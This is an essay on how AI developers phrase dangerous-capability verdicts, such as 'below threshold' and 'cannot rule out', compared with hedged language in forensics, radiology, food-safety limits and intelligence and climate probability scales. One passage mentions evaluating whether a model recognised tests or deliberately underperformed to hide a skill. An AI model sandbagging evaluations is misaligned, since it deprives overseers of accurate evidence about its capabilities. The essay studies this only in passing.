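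A verdict of "meets" can require as much judgement as "below". Under OpenAI's definition, a model has Critical cyber ability if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Two careful evaluators could agree about everything a model did in testing and still disagree about how many systems count as "many".

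Developers can restore some of the lost information with a few extra words. When OpenAI placed the earlier GPT-5.6 models below Critical, it explained that two of them could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits but could not carry out autonomous attacks from start to finish. Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 5 was "not close to substituting" for its research staff. "Not close" is vague, but it at least distinguishes the model from one just below the threshold.

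### When the line moves

"Below threshold" can mean different things in two reports if the developer changes the threshold between them. Anthropic revised two of its thresholds in spring 2026, before its August risk report.

The February version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the rulebook that contains its thresholds, set the threshold for automated AI research at AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this was ambiguous. According to Anthropic's public log of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026), it could mean doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve overall or doubling researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic specified the first meaning and described the edit as a clarification that did not significantly change the policy.

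Progress also depends on computing power and on how long experiments take, so researchers could become twice as productive while overall progress speeds up by much less. The same model could then be above the threshold if the threshold refers to researchers' productivity, but below it if the threshold refers to overall progress.

The other revision, in May, changed the threshold for novel weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, while the new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic said it wanted "to better track the threat model of concern". ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record of changes in company documents, reports that Anthropic presented this change too as a clarification.

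In its June system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model did not cross CB-2, though it called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". In the same sentence, it wrote that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The two statements are compatible under the new definition, but under the old one the second would read very much like a finding that the model had crossed CB-2.

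This doesn't prove that Mythos 5 would have failed the old test. ConductAtlas describes the old threshold as focused on "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", so the wording does not match exactly. But a "below CB-2" verdict from early 2026 and one from the autumn use different thresholds, and a reader can't tell this from the phrase alone.

There is a reasonable case for the new definition. Good reference software could "significantly help" an expert team with routine work, so a threshold with that wording might catch models that add little danger. A model that replaces the rarest specialists, by contrast, would remove what Anthropic considers the main barrier to novel weapons. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepted this as the primary scenario to worry about but objected to considering only that scenario. For example, a model might greatly speed up a weapons project for a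 team that already has its specialist, and the new definition does not obviously cover that case.

Anthropic disclosed both revisions. It published marked-up copies of the policy alongside its change log, and its August risk report has a separate section on each revision. Someone reading both documents could work out what had changed, but a legislator with a one-page summary probably couldn't.

### What people infer from an official limit

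Food safety authorities have long told the public about official limits. *Presenting information on regulation values improves the public’s sense of safety* (Murakami, Suzuki and Yamaguchi, 2017) surveyed 1,148 people in Japan about mercury in fish. All of them read that Japan sets a legal limit, and that some kinds of fish naturally exceed it and are exempt.

The participants were then split at random into three groups. One group of 367 got no explanation of where the limit came from. Another 387 read that the limit, 0.4 milligrams per kilogram, was based mainly on studies of human health. The remaining 394 read that it was a tenth of the lowest level at which such studies had found harm. Everyone then rated on a five-point scale how safe they felt about the limit.

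Across the whole sample, the explanations made no clear difference to safety ratings. Participants who read about the tenfold margin had 1.15 times the odds of giving a higher rating compared with those who read no explanation (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.53; a ratio of 1 would mean no difference). About 60% of all participants chose "neither safe nor unsafe".

However, among people who ate tuna and similar fish at least once a week, the group with the most mercury in their diet, reading about the tenfold margin roughly doubled the odds of a higher rating (odds ratio 2.04, interval 1.18 to 3.53). If 31% of a group felt safe, as in the whole sample, an odds ratio of 2.04 would raise this to about 48%.

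The researchers also asked women who were not pregnant how often they could eat such fish without concern if they were pregnant. Those who had read about the tenfold margin had 2.95 times the odds of answering three or more times a week, which the researchers counted as excessive. The interval ran from 0.93 to 9.32, and only about 24 of the 565 women across all groups gave such an answer. This is only a hint that reassurance about a limit might lead people to take more risk.

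The result for frequent tuna eaters also needs caution. The simplest version of the analysis made twelve comparisons, testing two explanations against none on three outcomes, in both the whole sample and the subgroup. Only this one was significant at the 5% level. If the explanations had no effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be a 46% chance of at least one such result. Murakami and colleagues also noted that Japan's history of mercury poisoning at Minamata may make its public unusual.

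The main weakness of this experiment as evidence about AI verdicts is that it tested explanations of a limit, and nobody in the survey learned whether a particular fish was below it. At most, it suggests that a stated margin can reassure the people most exposed to a risk.

But capability thresholds usually have no such margin. Fish just under the Japanese limit has about a tenth of the mercury level linked to harm, whereas a model just under CB-2 almost has the dangerous capability, because the threshold is defined by that capability. People used to food and pollution limits could therefore find "below threshold" more reassuring than they should.

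Anthropic's earlier policy included a safety margin, which it called a sixfold scaling buffer. In October 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish this buffer, and that its techniques could not predict such buffers with confidence. Toxicologists can set a safety margin by dividing a harmful dose by ten, but there is no agreed way to calculate a similar margin for a capability.

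### Explaining why a score is below the line

In the first half of 2025, developers often published reassuring verdicts without showing how the scores supported them. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Its o3 model had matched or beaten human experts on most biology tests, but OpenAI did not explain why it placed the model below the threshold or what score would have put it above. Google DeepMind reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests without human scores for comparison. Anthropic placed Claude Sonnet 4 below its threshold and stressed that it was weaker than Claude Opus 4. But Anthropic thought Opus 4 might be above the threshold, so a weaker model could be above it too.

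Critics objected at the time that strong scores don't support a reassuring verdict unless someone explains how the verdict follows from them. One possible explanation is that real projects are longer and messier than tests, so a model can beat experts on short questions and still be little help in a laboratory. This is plausible and could justify a very high threshold, but readers could not assess the argument when developers had not made it.

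Later reports explain more. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic states which scores it considers notable on its CB-1 tests, prints the scale its experts used and names the weaknesses behind its CB-2 verdict. OpenAI now separates the tests it used to assess each threshold from "additional informational assessments", so readers can tell which results were meant to inform the verdict. Anthropic's reasoning from comparisons between models has also improved. It placed Claude Sonnet 5 below its threshold for automated AI research because Sonnet 5 scored lower than Mythos 5 on every automated test, and this time the stronger model was also below the threshold. The argument is sound as long as the verdict on Mythos 5 was correct.

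Readers still don't know which result would have changed the CB-2 verdict. Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 did not reach the threshold, but asked what kind of higher number would have. Without an answer, readers can see that scores are rising but not how close they are to the threshold.

### The case for having a line

A developer must either release a model or not, even if the evidence is a matter of degree. That decision implies a cut-off, and a threshold makes the cut-off public. It also lets the developer choose the cut-off before knowing which model will reach it or how much a delay would cost. Mowshowitz argues that developers should honour thresholds even when they think a particular case shouldn't count, because people rushing towards a release will find reasons to make an exception.

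Written rules also let others check what a developer did. In its October 2024 review, Anthropic listed several ways it had fallen short of its first policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques. Nobody could have called that round late if the policy had promised only to test "regularly".

The easiest thresholds to check don't always matter most. Anyone can see that a score of 0.81 is above 0.80, but the score is only a proxy for the danger. "Functionally substitute" describes the danger much better, but outsiders can't check whether a model meets that description without Anthropic's evidence and considerable expertise.

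Even a numerical threshold doesn't always decide the verdict. On a test of the ability to run influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safety training scored within the range Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test seemed to have become too easy and used simulated people as targets. Those are good reasons to doubt the score, but they also show how much discretion a developer has after a model reaches a threshold.

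Thresholds can also distort decisions. If crossing one brings burdensome obligations, a developer has a reason to find that its model has not crossed it. GovAI reports that Anthropic cited perverse incentives in its old policy as one reason for rewriting it in February 2026. In the new version, Anthropic presents its table of thresholds and matching protections as recommendations for the whole industry, alongside the measures it plans to take itself. This change may reduce the pressure to call a model "below threshold", but it also weakens the commitment to add protections when a model crosses a threshold, which is what made the thresholds useful.

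Fixing every threshold permanently would not solve this because, as Mowshowitz points out, a developer that could never loosen a rule would avoid writing strict ones. Mowshowitz would still allow changes backed by good evidence, but wants a much higher bar for them, especially when a model is about to reach the threshold.

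## What "cannot rule out" tells a reader

When a developer can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, it still has to decide whether to add safeguards. That decision depends on where it puts the burden of proof. A developer that adds safeguards because it "cannot rule out" a capability is treating the model as dangerous until tests show otherwise.

### Two burdens of proof

Suppose that after all its tests, a developer estimates a 20% chance that a model can help novices make a biological weapon. Under a proof-of-danger rule, the developer adds safeguards only if it has shown that the model has this capability, which might mean a probability of at least 95%. Because 20% is below that threshold, the developer writes that it has "no definitive evidence" and releases the model without extra safeguards.

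Under a rule-out rule, the developer adds safeguards unless it has shown that the model lacks the capability, which might mean showing that the probability the model has it is below 5%. With the same test results as before, the developer now writes that it "cannot rule out" the capability and adds safeguards. Both this statement and its earlier one are true.

| Chance that the model has the capability | Proof-of-danger rule | Rule-out rule |
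|---|---|---|
| 2% | No extra safeguards | No extra safeguards |
| 20% | No extra safeguards | Safeguards |
| 80% | No extra safeguards | Safeguards |
| 97% | Safeguards | Safeguards |

Neither "cannot rule out" nor "no definitive evidence" shows whether the chance that a model has a dangerous capability is closer to 20% or 80%.

Where to put the burden of proof depends on how much harm each mistake does. Let *H* be the harm from leaving a capable model without safeguards, and *C* the harm from putting unnecessary safeguards on a harmless one. If the probability of the capability is *p*, the average harm is *pH* without safeguards and (1 − *p*)*C* with them. Safeguards are therefore worth adding when *p* is greater than *C* / (*C* + *H*).

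A 5% cut-off makes sense if leaving a capable model unprotected is 19 times as bad as restricting a harmless one, while a 95% cut-off makes sense only if restricting the harmless model is 19 times as bad. Criminal courts accept roughly that ratio because they consider it much worse to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one, but it is hard to defend for a weapon that could kill thousands of people. With a 20% chance of the capability, safeguards are worthwhile if *H* is more than four times *C*. The formula assumes that the safeguards work, so the case for them is weaker if they stop only half of the harm.

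A proof-of-danger rule also lets a developer that tests badly release its model freely, because bad tests find little evidence of danger. A rule-out rule gives the developer a reason to test well, since it cannot clear the model with bad tests. That reason disappears if the developer has already decided to add the safeguards, because better tests would then change nothing about the release.

### The change of 2025

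At the start of 2025, the leading developers were still saying that their models lacked dangerous biological capabilities. But in May, Anthropic was unable to rule out that Claude Opus 4 could give the kind of help with weapons that its policy then called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), and it released the model with the matching safeguards. Within about three months, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had also said that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities.

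The practice then spread. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* cites a 2026 industry safety report, which found that several laboratories had recently added restrictions because they could not rule out that their models might help novices develop chemical or biological weapons.

One company after another can go from ruling a capability out to saying it cannot rule it out, without any of them discovering that its model could help make a weapon. Suppose a developer must get the probability that its model has the capability below 5% to rule it out, and its test has a 5% false-alarm rate. If the probability before testing is 20%, Bayes' rule requires a detection rate of at least 80%. If models have improved so much that the starting probability is 60%, the test needs a detection rate of about 97%. A test that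 was sensitive enough to rule the capability out for last year's model may therefore not be sensitive enough for this year's.

Developers also had reason to doubt one of the main arguments for a rule-out, that weapons work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and can't get from a text. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, warned that safety assessments relying on this argument may create a false sense of security. One of their cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive.

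One success shows that a determined person can get past the obstacle, but not how many would. Making an explosive is also a different task from growing a virus. In the laboratory trial with 153 people, AI made no significant difference to whether they finished the task, which is evidence that it doesn't help novices. A developer that takes both results seriously will struggle to prove either that its model can help a novice or that it can't.

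### The ChatGPT agent verdict

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could research a topic over many steps, operate a web browser and run code. OpenAI wrote in the *ChatGPT agent System Card* that it would "treat this launch as High capability" in biology and chemistry and activate the safeguards for that level. It also wrote that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, its definition of High capability.

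The wording of this verdict fits a rule that requires proof of danger, but OpenAI's action fits one that requires proof of safety. A company following the first rule could have written that it did "not have definitive evidence" and released the model without further safeguards, whereas OpenAI used the phrase to introduce a precaution. Quoting only the part about evidence makes the model sound harmless, while quoting only "High capability" makes it sound as if OpenAI had proved the danger.

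Lacking "definitive" evidence could also mean having no evidence at all or having several worrying results that fall short of proof. OpenAI's wording doesn't distinguish between the two, although its decision to act suggests that it had some evidence.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an organisation that works on nuclear and biological dangers, wrote in *Risky Business* that OpenAI "believes there is a risk" that the agent could meaningfully help novices, and was taking a precautionary approach. This is a fair reading of the decision, but it sounds more worrying than the verdict itself, in which OpenAI described evidence it lacked rather than a risk it believed in. NTI had to infer that belief from the missing evidence, and a reader with less background might infer something different.

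### Gemini 4 Argon

AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that on 30 September 2026 Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being. "Safety concerns" could mean that Google had found a dangerous ability or that it had been unable to rule one out. Restricting access is a reasonable response to either, so a reader can't tell from the restriction alone which it was.

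Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines a critical capability level as one at which, without mitigations, a model "may pose heightened risk of severe harm". If a developer can't rule out that a model has reached such a level, the model may have an ability that may raise the risk of severe harm if nobody adds protections. Readers can easily miss one of those three conditions and conclude that the model is dangerous.

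Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) assesses the model's chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons capabilities against a critical capability level and, separately, a tracked capability level, a newer tier in Google's framework. Readers therefore need to know which level Google did or didn't rule out. The same chapter covers whether Argon recognised tests or deliberately underperformed. Both matter more for a rule-out than for a positive finding, because underperforming can hide a skill the model has but can't produce evidence of one it lacks.

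The report is much firmer on automated AI research. One finding is that "There is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D." The next is that some parts of the work are becoming automated while humans remain involved. With the burden of proof on showing absence, the first finding needs strong support, because it is a claim that significant acceleration is absent, not just that Google failed to find it. It also covers only end-to-end acceleration, which leaves room for large gains in individual steps such as writing code.

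Unlike reassuring verdicts, precautionary ones tend to carry over from one model to the next. About two weeks after Argon, Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, which *AI #192* (Mowshowitz, 2026) described as apparently a large leap over Argon. Ruling out a capability in Argon would not rule it out in a stronger model. But if Google couldn't rule it out in Argon, it would have at least as much reason for caution with Carbon, unless it had better tests by then.

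### An alarm or a formality

People can misread "cannot rule out" in two opposite ways. If testers use it to mean a 20% chance that a model has the capability, some readers will think the testers found the capability and treat the chance as close to 100%. Others will take the phrase as a formality that a cautious company writes about everything, and treat the chance as zero.

Readers can easily fall into the alarmed reading when an article puts different kinds of evidence together. The Bulletin extract opens with Anthropic restricting Claude Mythos Preview because it could discover and exploit unknown software vulnerabilities. It then says that other developers share such concerns, and gives the example of laboratories that could not rule out that their models would help novices make weapons. A hurried reader could easily remember both as abilities that testers had found, although testers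 had found only the first and had been unable to rule out the second.

In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had Critical cyber ability. Only weeks later, it found that the model did. Anyone who had dismissed the statement as legal caution would have had less time to prepare. This single case doesn't show how often such warnings turn out to be right.

### "Cannot be excluded" in forensic reports

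Forensic scientists use almost the same phrase when they report that a suspect "cannot be excluded" as the source of a stain from a crime scene. The more other people their test would exclude, the stronger this evidence is against the suspect.

An expert could say that a suspect "cannot be excluded" after either a strong test or a weak one, even though the suspect's chance of being the source would be very different. In a town of 10,000 adults, one of whom left the stain, a test that excludes 999 of every 1,000 innocent people would leave about 11 candidates, including the real source. With no other evidence, a suspect who is not excluded would have about a 9% chance of being that person. If the test excluded only half of innocent people, it would leave about 5,000 candidates, and the suspect's chance would be 0.02%.

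Courts often don't get the information they need to tell such cases apart. Martire and van Golde (2026), in *Auditing the logical sufficiency of expert evidence*, examined the evidence of all eleven experts in an Australian murder prosecution that ended in a conviction in 2013. Each researcher independently checked the available ten written reports and eight transcripts of testimony for eight kinds of information a court needs to judge an expert's opinion.

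All eleven experts gave an opinion and said what it was based on, and ten described their training. But only three gave any information about how accurately they could make such judgements, only one about whether other experts agreed, and only one about the validity of the methods. So the evidence could look complete and still leave out how often the expert would be wrong.

This was a single case, more than a decade old, from the files of an organisation that investigates possible wrongful convictions. The researchers also counted even cursory information as present, so their figures may make the experts look better than they were. Similarly, system cards usually describe the tests and the conclusion at length but rarely estimate how often the same process would fail to clear a harmless model.

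Jurors can also misread weak evidence even when an expert describes its strength. In experiments published in 2013, Martire and other colleagues gave people a summary of a theft trial and varied how strongly the expert evidence pointed to guilt and whether the expert described that strength in words or numbers. Evidence that weakly supported guilt tended to make people *less* confident that the accused was guilty. This "weak evidence effect" was clearest when the expert used words.

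Taken at face value, a finding that favours guilt should never lower belief in guilt. If the finding is twice as likely when the accused is guilty as when they are innocent, it should raise a 50% belief in guilt to 67%. But people who lower their belief may be reacting to what the expert did not say. A juror who expects a prosecution expert to have strong evidence may conclude from a weak statement that nothing better exists. Students in Harris and colleagues' experiment similarly marked down an applicant whose maths teacher praised only punctuality.

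Similarly, a system card reader who expects a dangerous model to produce unmistakable proof may take "cannot rule out" as good news, reasoning that the company looked hard and found nothing worse. The experiments show that people can treat weak support for a claim as evidence against it. But the jurors read statements of weak support rather than the phrase "cannot rule out", so the results don't show how common this reaction would be among regulators or executives.

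### Hedging in radiology reports

Radiologists face this problem daily, because they often can't be sure what a scan shows and other doctors must decide on treatment from their reports. *Radiology reporting* (Brady, 2018) reviews the phrases radiologists use to avoid committing themselves. One of the most disliked is "clinical correlation recommended", a request that the other doctor interpret the scan in light of the patient's condition.

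In a survey that Brady describes, both radiologists and other clinicians generally understood the phrase in that sense. But 28% of clinicians and 26% of radiologists thought it was meaningless, hedging or an attempt to shift responsibility to the clinicians. Readers can hardly be blamed for ignoring a phrase that over a quarter of the profession that writes it sees this way. Brady argues that referring doctors come to see consistently hedged reports as useless, and quotes the advice to "get off the fence or explain why you are on it".

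In a later study, *Communication in radiology*, da Silva, Mendes and colleagues (2022) asked 56 radiologists and 50 referring physicians at a Brazilian cancer centre to rank ten common terms of this kind from 1 (most against a diagnosis) to 10 (most in favour). Agreement was poor, with kappa ranging from 0.10 to 0.35 on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

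| Term | Average rank, radiologists | Average rank, referring physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Probably | 7.75 | 8.03 |
| Possible | 6.93 | 7.79 |
| Indeterminate | 4.54 | 4.91 |
| Unlikely | 2.66 | 2.85 |

The averages are mostly close, except for "possible". Radiologists placed it clearly below "probably", while the physicians who read their reports hardly distinguished the two. If people read "cannot rule out" as "possible", and "possible" as nearly "probable", even careful readers can arrive at the alarmed misreading.

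"Indeterminate" is probably the closest of the ten terms to an inconclusive capability verdict. Its average rank is near the middle, but individual radiologists ranked it anywhere from 1 to 10 and physicians anywhere from 1 to 9. Some of this spread is probably noise. At least one radiologist also gave the lowest rank to "compatible", which most considered among the strongest terms, so someone may have read the scale backwards. The ranks are only relative, so they can't be converted into probabilities.

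"Cannot be excluded" was not among the terms. Doctors who exchange reports every day have far more practice with each other's language than a legislator has with a system card, which makes the poor agreement more worrying for AI verdicts.

### If every model gets the same verdict

Brady's complaint about constant hedging applies to developers too. If they say of every new model that they cannot rule out a capability, readers learn nothing about a particular model from that statement.

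How strongly a "cannot rule out" verdict suggests danger depends on how often developers clear harmless models. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models have a dangerous capability, and that developers fail to rule it out in 95 of those. With good tests, they might also fail to clear 90 of the 900 harmless models. Just over half of the models with a "cannot rule out" verdict would then be dangerous, which is a serious warning. With weak tests, they might fail to clear 810 of the harmless models. Only about 10% of the models with the verdict would then be dangerous, about the same share as before any testing.

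Developers still give negative verdicts. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary of Google's document, reports that this earlier model reached an alert threshold for cybersecurity but not the critical capability level. This verdict is more informative than "cannot rule out" because it places the model between two thresholds.

Anthropic's CB-2 verdict on Claude Mythos 5.1 is another example. Outside reviewers agreed in *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* that the model was unlikely to cross the threshold. But they thought the verdict depended too much on subjective evaluations by a few experts, and that poor elicitation may have affected one of the automated tests. "Unlikely" is also weaker than "does not cross". If it meant a 20% chance of crossing, a strict rule-out rule would still require safeguards, such as the extra restrictions Anthropic kept.

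The objection is stronger for verdicts about help to novices. OpenAI classified ChatGPT agent as High in biology as a precaution in July 2025, and did the same with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The two models have the same classification even though more than a year of rapid progress separates them.

Defenders of the practice can reply that the verdict's main purpose is to trigger safeguards, which protect people even if the wording is uninformative. According to NTI, OpenAI's research indicated that someone using the agent to make a weapon would probably have to question it repeatedly over weeks or months, which gives a company time to notice and intervene. If so, monitoring could prevent a catastrophe even though nobody had established whether the model could contribute to one.

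This is a good reply as long as the safeguards are real. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI published a fair amount about how their safeguards worked, but Google DeepMind disclosed almost nothing, and xAI mentioned "filters" without explaining what they were. When a developer classifies a model as a precaution but doesn't describe the safeguards, readers get neither a clear finding about the model nor a reason to feel protected from it.

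Safeguards also burden people doing legitimate research, and if no result could justify lifting them, that burden would be permanent. OpenAI named laboratory uplift studies as evidence that might change Astra's classification but did not say what result would be enough.

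## Probability words in climate assessment and intelligence analysis

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies warned that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellite states "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, what odds the phrase meant. Kent put them at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but the planners had assumed much lower odds. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he then asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

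The board had agreed on a phrase but not on how likely an attack was. A member who meant 20% and one who meant 80% would have advised very different preparations, but neither had any reason to ask what the other meant.

Heuer (1999), in the chapter *Biases in Estimating Probabilities* of *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, describes an experiment in which 23 NATO military officers read sentences that were identical except for a probability phrase, such as "highly unlikely", and gave the probability they thought each phrase meant. They broadly agreed about "better than even" and disagreed widely about other phrases. A well-known chart shows their answers alongside shaded ranges proposed by Kent. *Probablement, Wahrscheinlich, Likely?* (Rakotondravony, Ding and Harrison, 2022) describes the chart as Kent's survey of intelligence officers, but this seems to be a mistake, since Heuer attributes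 only the shaded ranges to Kent.

Readers agree more on the meaning of some words than on that of "serious possibility". In a questionnaire whose results the CIA published, 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers showed a satisfactory consensus on "likely" and "probable". But even "probably" can cause misunderstanding. Heuer spent months arguing with a colleague about whether a source was probably genuine or probably under hostile control. When they finally gave numbers, each put the chance of being right at 51% or more, so they had hardly disagreed.

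### Two official scales

Kent and his colleague Max Foster tried to prevent such misunderstandings by giving each phrase a number. They first assigned odds to 11 phrases, but soon decided that intelligence was too inexact for such fine distinctions. In their next attempt, they started with the numbers and used only five levels. "Probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12 percentage points, and "almost certainly not" meant 7%, give or take about 5.

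Kent kept "possible" off the list of odds. He wanted analysts to use it only when something important might happen and they couldn't estimate how likely it was, and never to strengthen it with a word like "serious". "Cannot rule out" serves much the same purpose in a system card. Kent also expected "possible" to lose its force if analysts used it for things of little consequence, which resembles Brady's complaint about constant hedging in radiology.

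Some of Kent's colleagues objected that artificial definitions give language a false precision. They also argued that many readers would miss the intended meaning anyway, which Kent admitted. He gave up the idea of printing the chart in every estimate.

US intelligence agencies now have an official scale of probability words in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203). *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested this scale on the public. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, has its own scale, which *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022) compares with those of NATO and the European Food Safety Authority.

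| ICD 203 term | Range | IPCC term | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 66–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Very likely | 90–100% |
| Almost certainly | 95–99% | Virtually certain | 99–100% |

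In American intelligence reports, an event with a 60% chance is "likely" and one with an 85% chance is "very likely." In climate reports, the same events are "about as likely as not" and "likely." So if a developer wrote that a model was "unlikely" to have a capability, readers from these two fields could take the word to mean different probabilities.

The American ranges meet without overlapping, while the IPCC's are nested, so a 5% chance is both "very unlikely" and "unlikely" on the IPCC's scale. As with "no evidence", readers can take a weaker term as a hint only if they know stronger ones exist. Teigen gives the example of an intelligence report that calls a terrorist attack "unlikely". This will reassure most people, but someone who knows the scale will notice that "highly" is missing.

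Neither scale is much use for very small probabilities. ICD 203 has no term for chances below 1%, and the IPCC has only one, "exceptionally unlikely", for all of them. That term covers both a one-in-200 chance and a one-in-a-million chance, although the first is 5,000 times as likely. For a harm that could kill thousands of people, that difference can decide whether a risk is acceptable.

### Likelihood and confidence

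A single probability doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. Suppose one model succeeds in 2 of 10 attempts at a task and another in 200 of 1,000. Both have an observed success rate of 20%. If each then succeeds five more times in a row, the first model's rate rises to 47% (7 of 15), while the second's rises only to 20.4% (205 of 1,005).

The IPCC uses separate scales for likelihood and confidence. Likelihood is how probable an outcome is. Confidence is how well supported a finding is, which IPCC authors judge by the quality and quantity of the evidence and how far other scientists agree. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), which describes a dataset of IPCC statements, lists five levels of confidence, from "very low" to "very high". IPCC authors leave most findings with very low confidence out of the final reports.

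van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2019), in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, make a similar distinction between direct uncertainty about a fact and indirect uncertainty about the science behind it. They use the example of a coin that someone has tossed and covered. The probability of heads is one half if the coin is fair. But if the coin came from a trickster, it might have two heads, and the statement "one half" does not convey that doubt.

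Anthropic held its CB-2 judgement on Claude Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty", a phrase that doesn't separate how likely the model is to be above the threshold from how strong the evidence is. In the IPCC's terms, the company could have written that the model was "unlikely" to be above the threshold and that it had "medium confidence" in this finding. The distinction helps a developer decide whether to wait for more evidence. If it has to decide today, a 20% chance of a dangerous capability justifies the same safeguards whether the evidence is strong or weak. But if the evidence is weak, another month of testing is more likely to change the estimate, so there is a better case for waiting.

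"Low confidence" is also easy to misread as "unlikely". If a developer has low confidence in its finding that a model is harmless, people should be more worried, because the finding could easily be wrong.

Warnings about weak evidence can disappear before a report reaches the public. In 2002 the British government published a dossier on Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction. An official review later concluded that the dossier had not made clear enough intelligence officials' warnings about the limits of their evidence. Van der Bles and colleagues point out that the original, non-public assessments had included these warnings.

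### Whether readers follow the scales

Wintle and colleagues summarise two studies by Budescu and colleagues of how people read the IPCC's probability terms. In one, participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports, for example that heat waves will "very likely" become more frequent, and estimated the range of probabilities each sentence was meant to convey. One group could click on a link to the official definitions, and another saw the numerical range in brackets beside the words. Participants' ranges overlapped with the official ones by an average of 18.5% with the link and 33.6% with the brackets. Participants with the link used it only about one time in eight.

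The other study also had a group that saw no definitions. Their best estimates fell within the official range 21% of the time, compared with 19% for people who saw the table of definitions and 30% for people who saw the numbers in the text. Estimates also tended towards 50%. The averages for "likely" and "unlikely" were 54% and 44%, only 10 points apart, although the IPCC defines these words as above 66% and below 33%.

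Budescu and colleagues found that people's interpretations of the probability words were related to their political ideology and their beliefs about climate change. Some of the low numbers people gave for "likely" may therefore reflect disagreement with the scientists more than misunderstanding of the word.

Wintle and colleagues ran a similar experiment with ICD 203. They recruited 924 members of the public, just over half from Australia, and randomly assigned each to one of four formats. Everyone read the same eight sentences from US intelligence reports, such as a forecast that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate. For each sentence, participants gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability they thought the authors meant.

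The researchers then measured how much each participant's range overlapped with the official one. If someone thinks "very unlikely" means 1–15%, and the official range is 5–20%, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together, so the overlap is 53%.

| Format | Average overlap | Best estimates within the official range |
|---|---|---|
| No definitions | 32% | 59% |
| Link to a table of definitions | 39% | 64% |
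| Definition appears when the mouse is over the word | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets beside the word | 66% | 82% |

Only the brackets made a large difference. About half of the people with a link never opened it, and the rest opened it for an average of two of the eight sentences. System cards may have the same problem, because developers often define their terms in a separate framework. Someone who reads that a model is "High" in biology would have to find another document to learn what OpenAI means by it, and these results suggest that few would.

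The result for brackets is weaker than it looks because participants could see the correct range when they gave their estimates. The experiment shows that they noticed the range and mostly accepted it, but not that they would remember it a week later or make better decisions. Even with the range printed in the sentence, nearly a fifth of best estimates fell outside it.

People followed ICD 203 much better than the IPCC's scale, even without definitions. Wintle and colleagues think this is partly because ICD 203's ranges don't overlap. They also found less drift towards 50%. Participants' average estimates were 73% for "likely" and 29% for "unlikely", both slightly further from 50% than the midpoints of the official ranges. Only estimates for the strongest terms drifted towards 50%. The drift in the IPCC studies therefore seems to depend on the scale, the topic or the readers.

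Experts do not always follow the scales either. Wintle and colleagues cite a study in which weather forecasters, who learn to attach particular numbers to particular phrases, still varied a great deal when the context changed. In another, Canadian intelligence analysts' own understanding of probability terms didn't match the official definitions. If developers adopted a scale, both their staff and their readers would need to follow it.

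Words for very small chances cause the largest errors. European guidelines for drug labels reserve "rare" for side effects with a probability between 0.01% and 0.1%. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies of lay readers and found that these readers took "rare" to mean about 10% on average, at least 100 times the official probability.

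But this average depends partly on how researchers ask the question. In one of the studies, 262 breast cancer patients were asked to match "rare" to a chance from a list between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, and 58% chose 1 in 10,000, which is within the official range. People asked for their own percentage may rarely think of one as small as 0.01%. A reader who says "10%" may just mean "small", and may not do as much to avoid the risk as someone who really expected it one time in ten.

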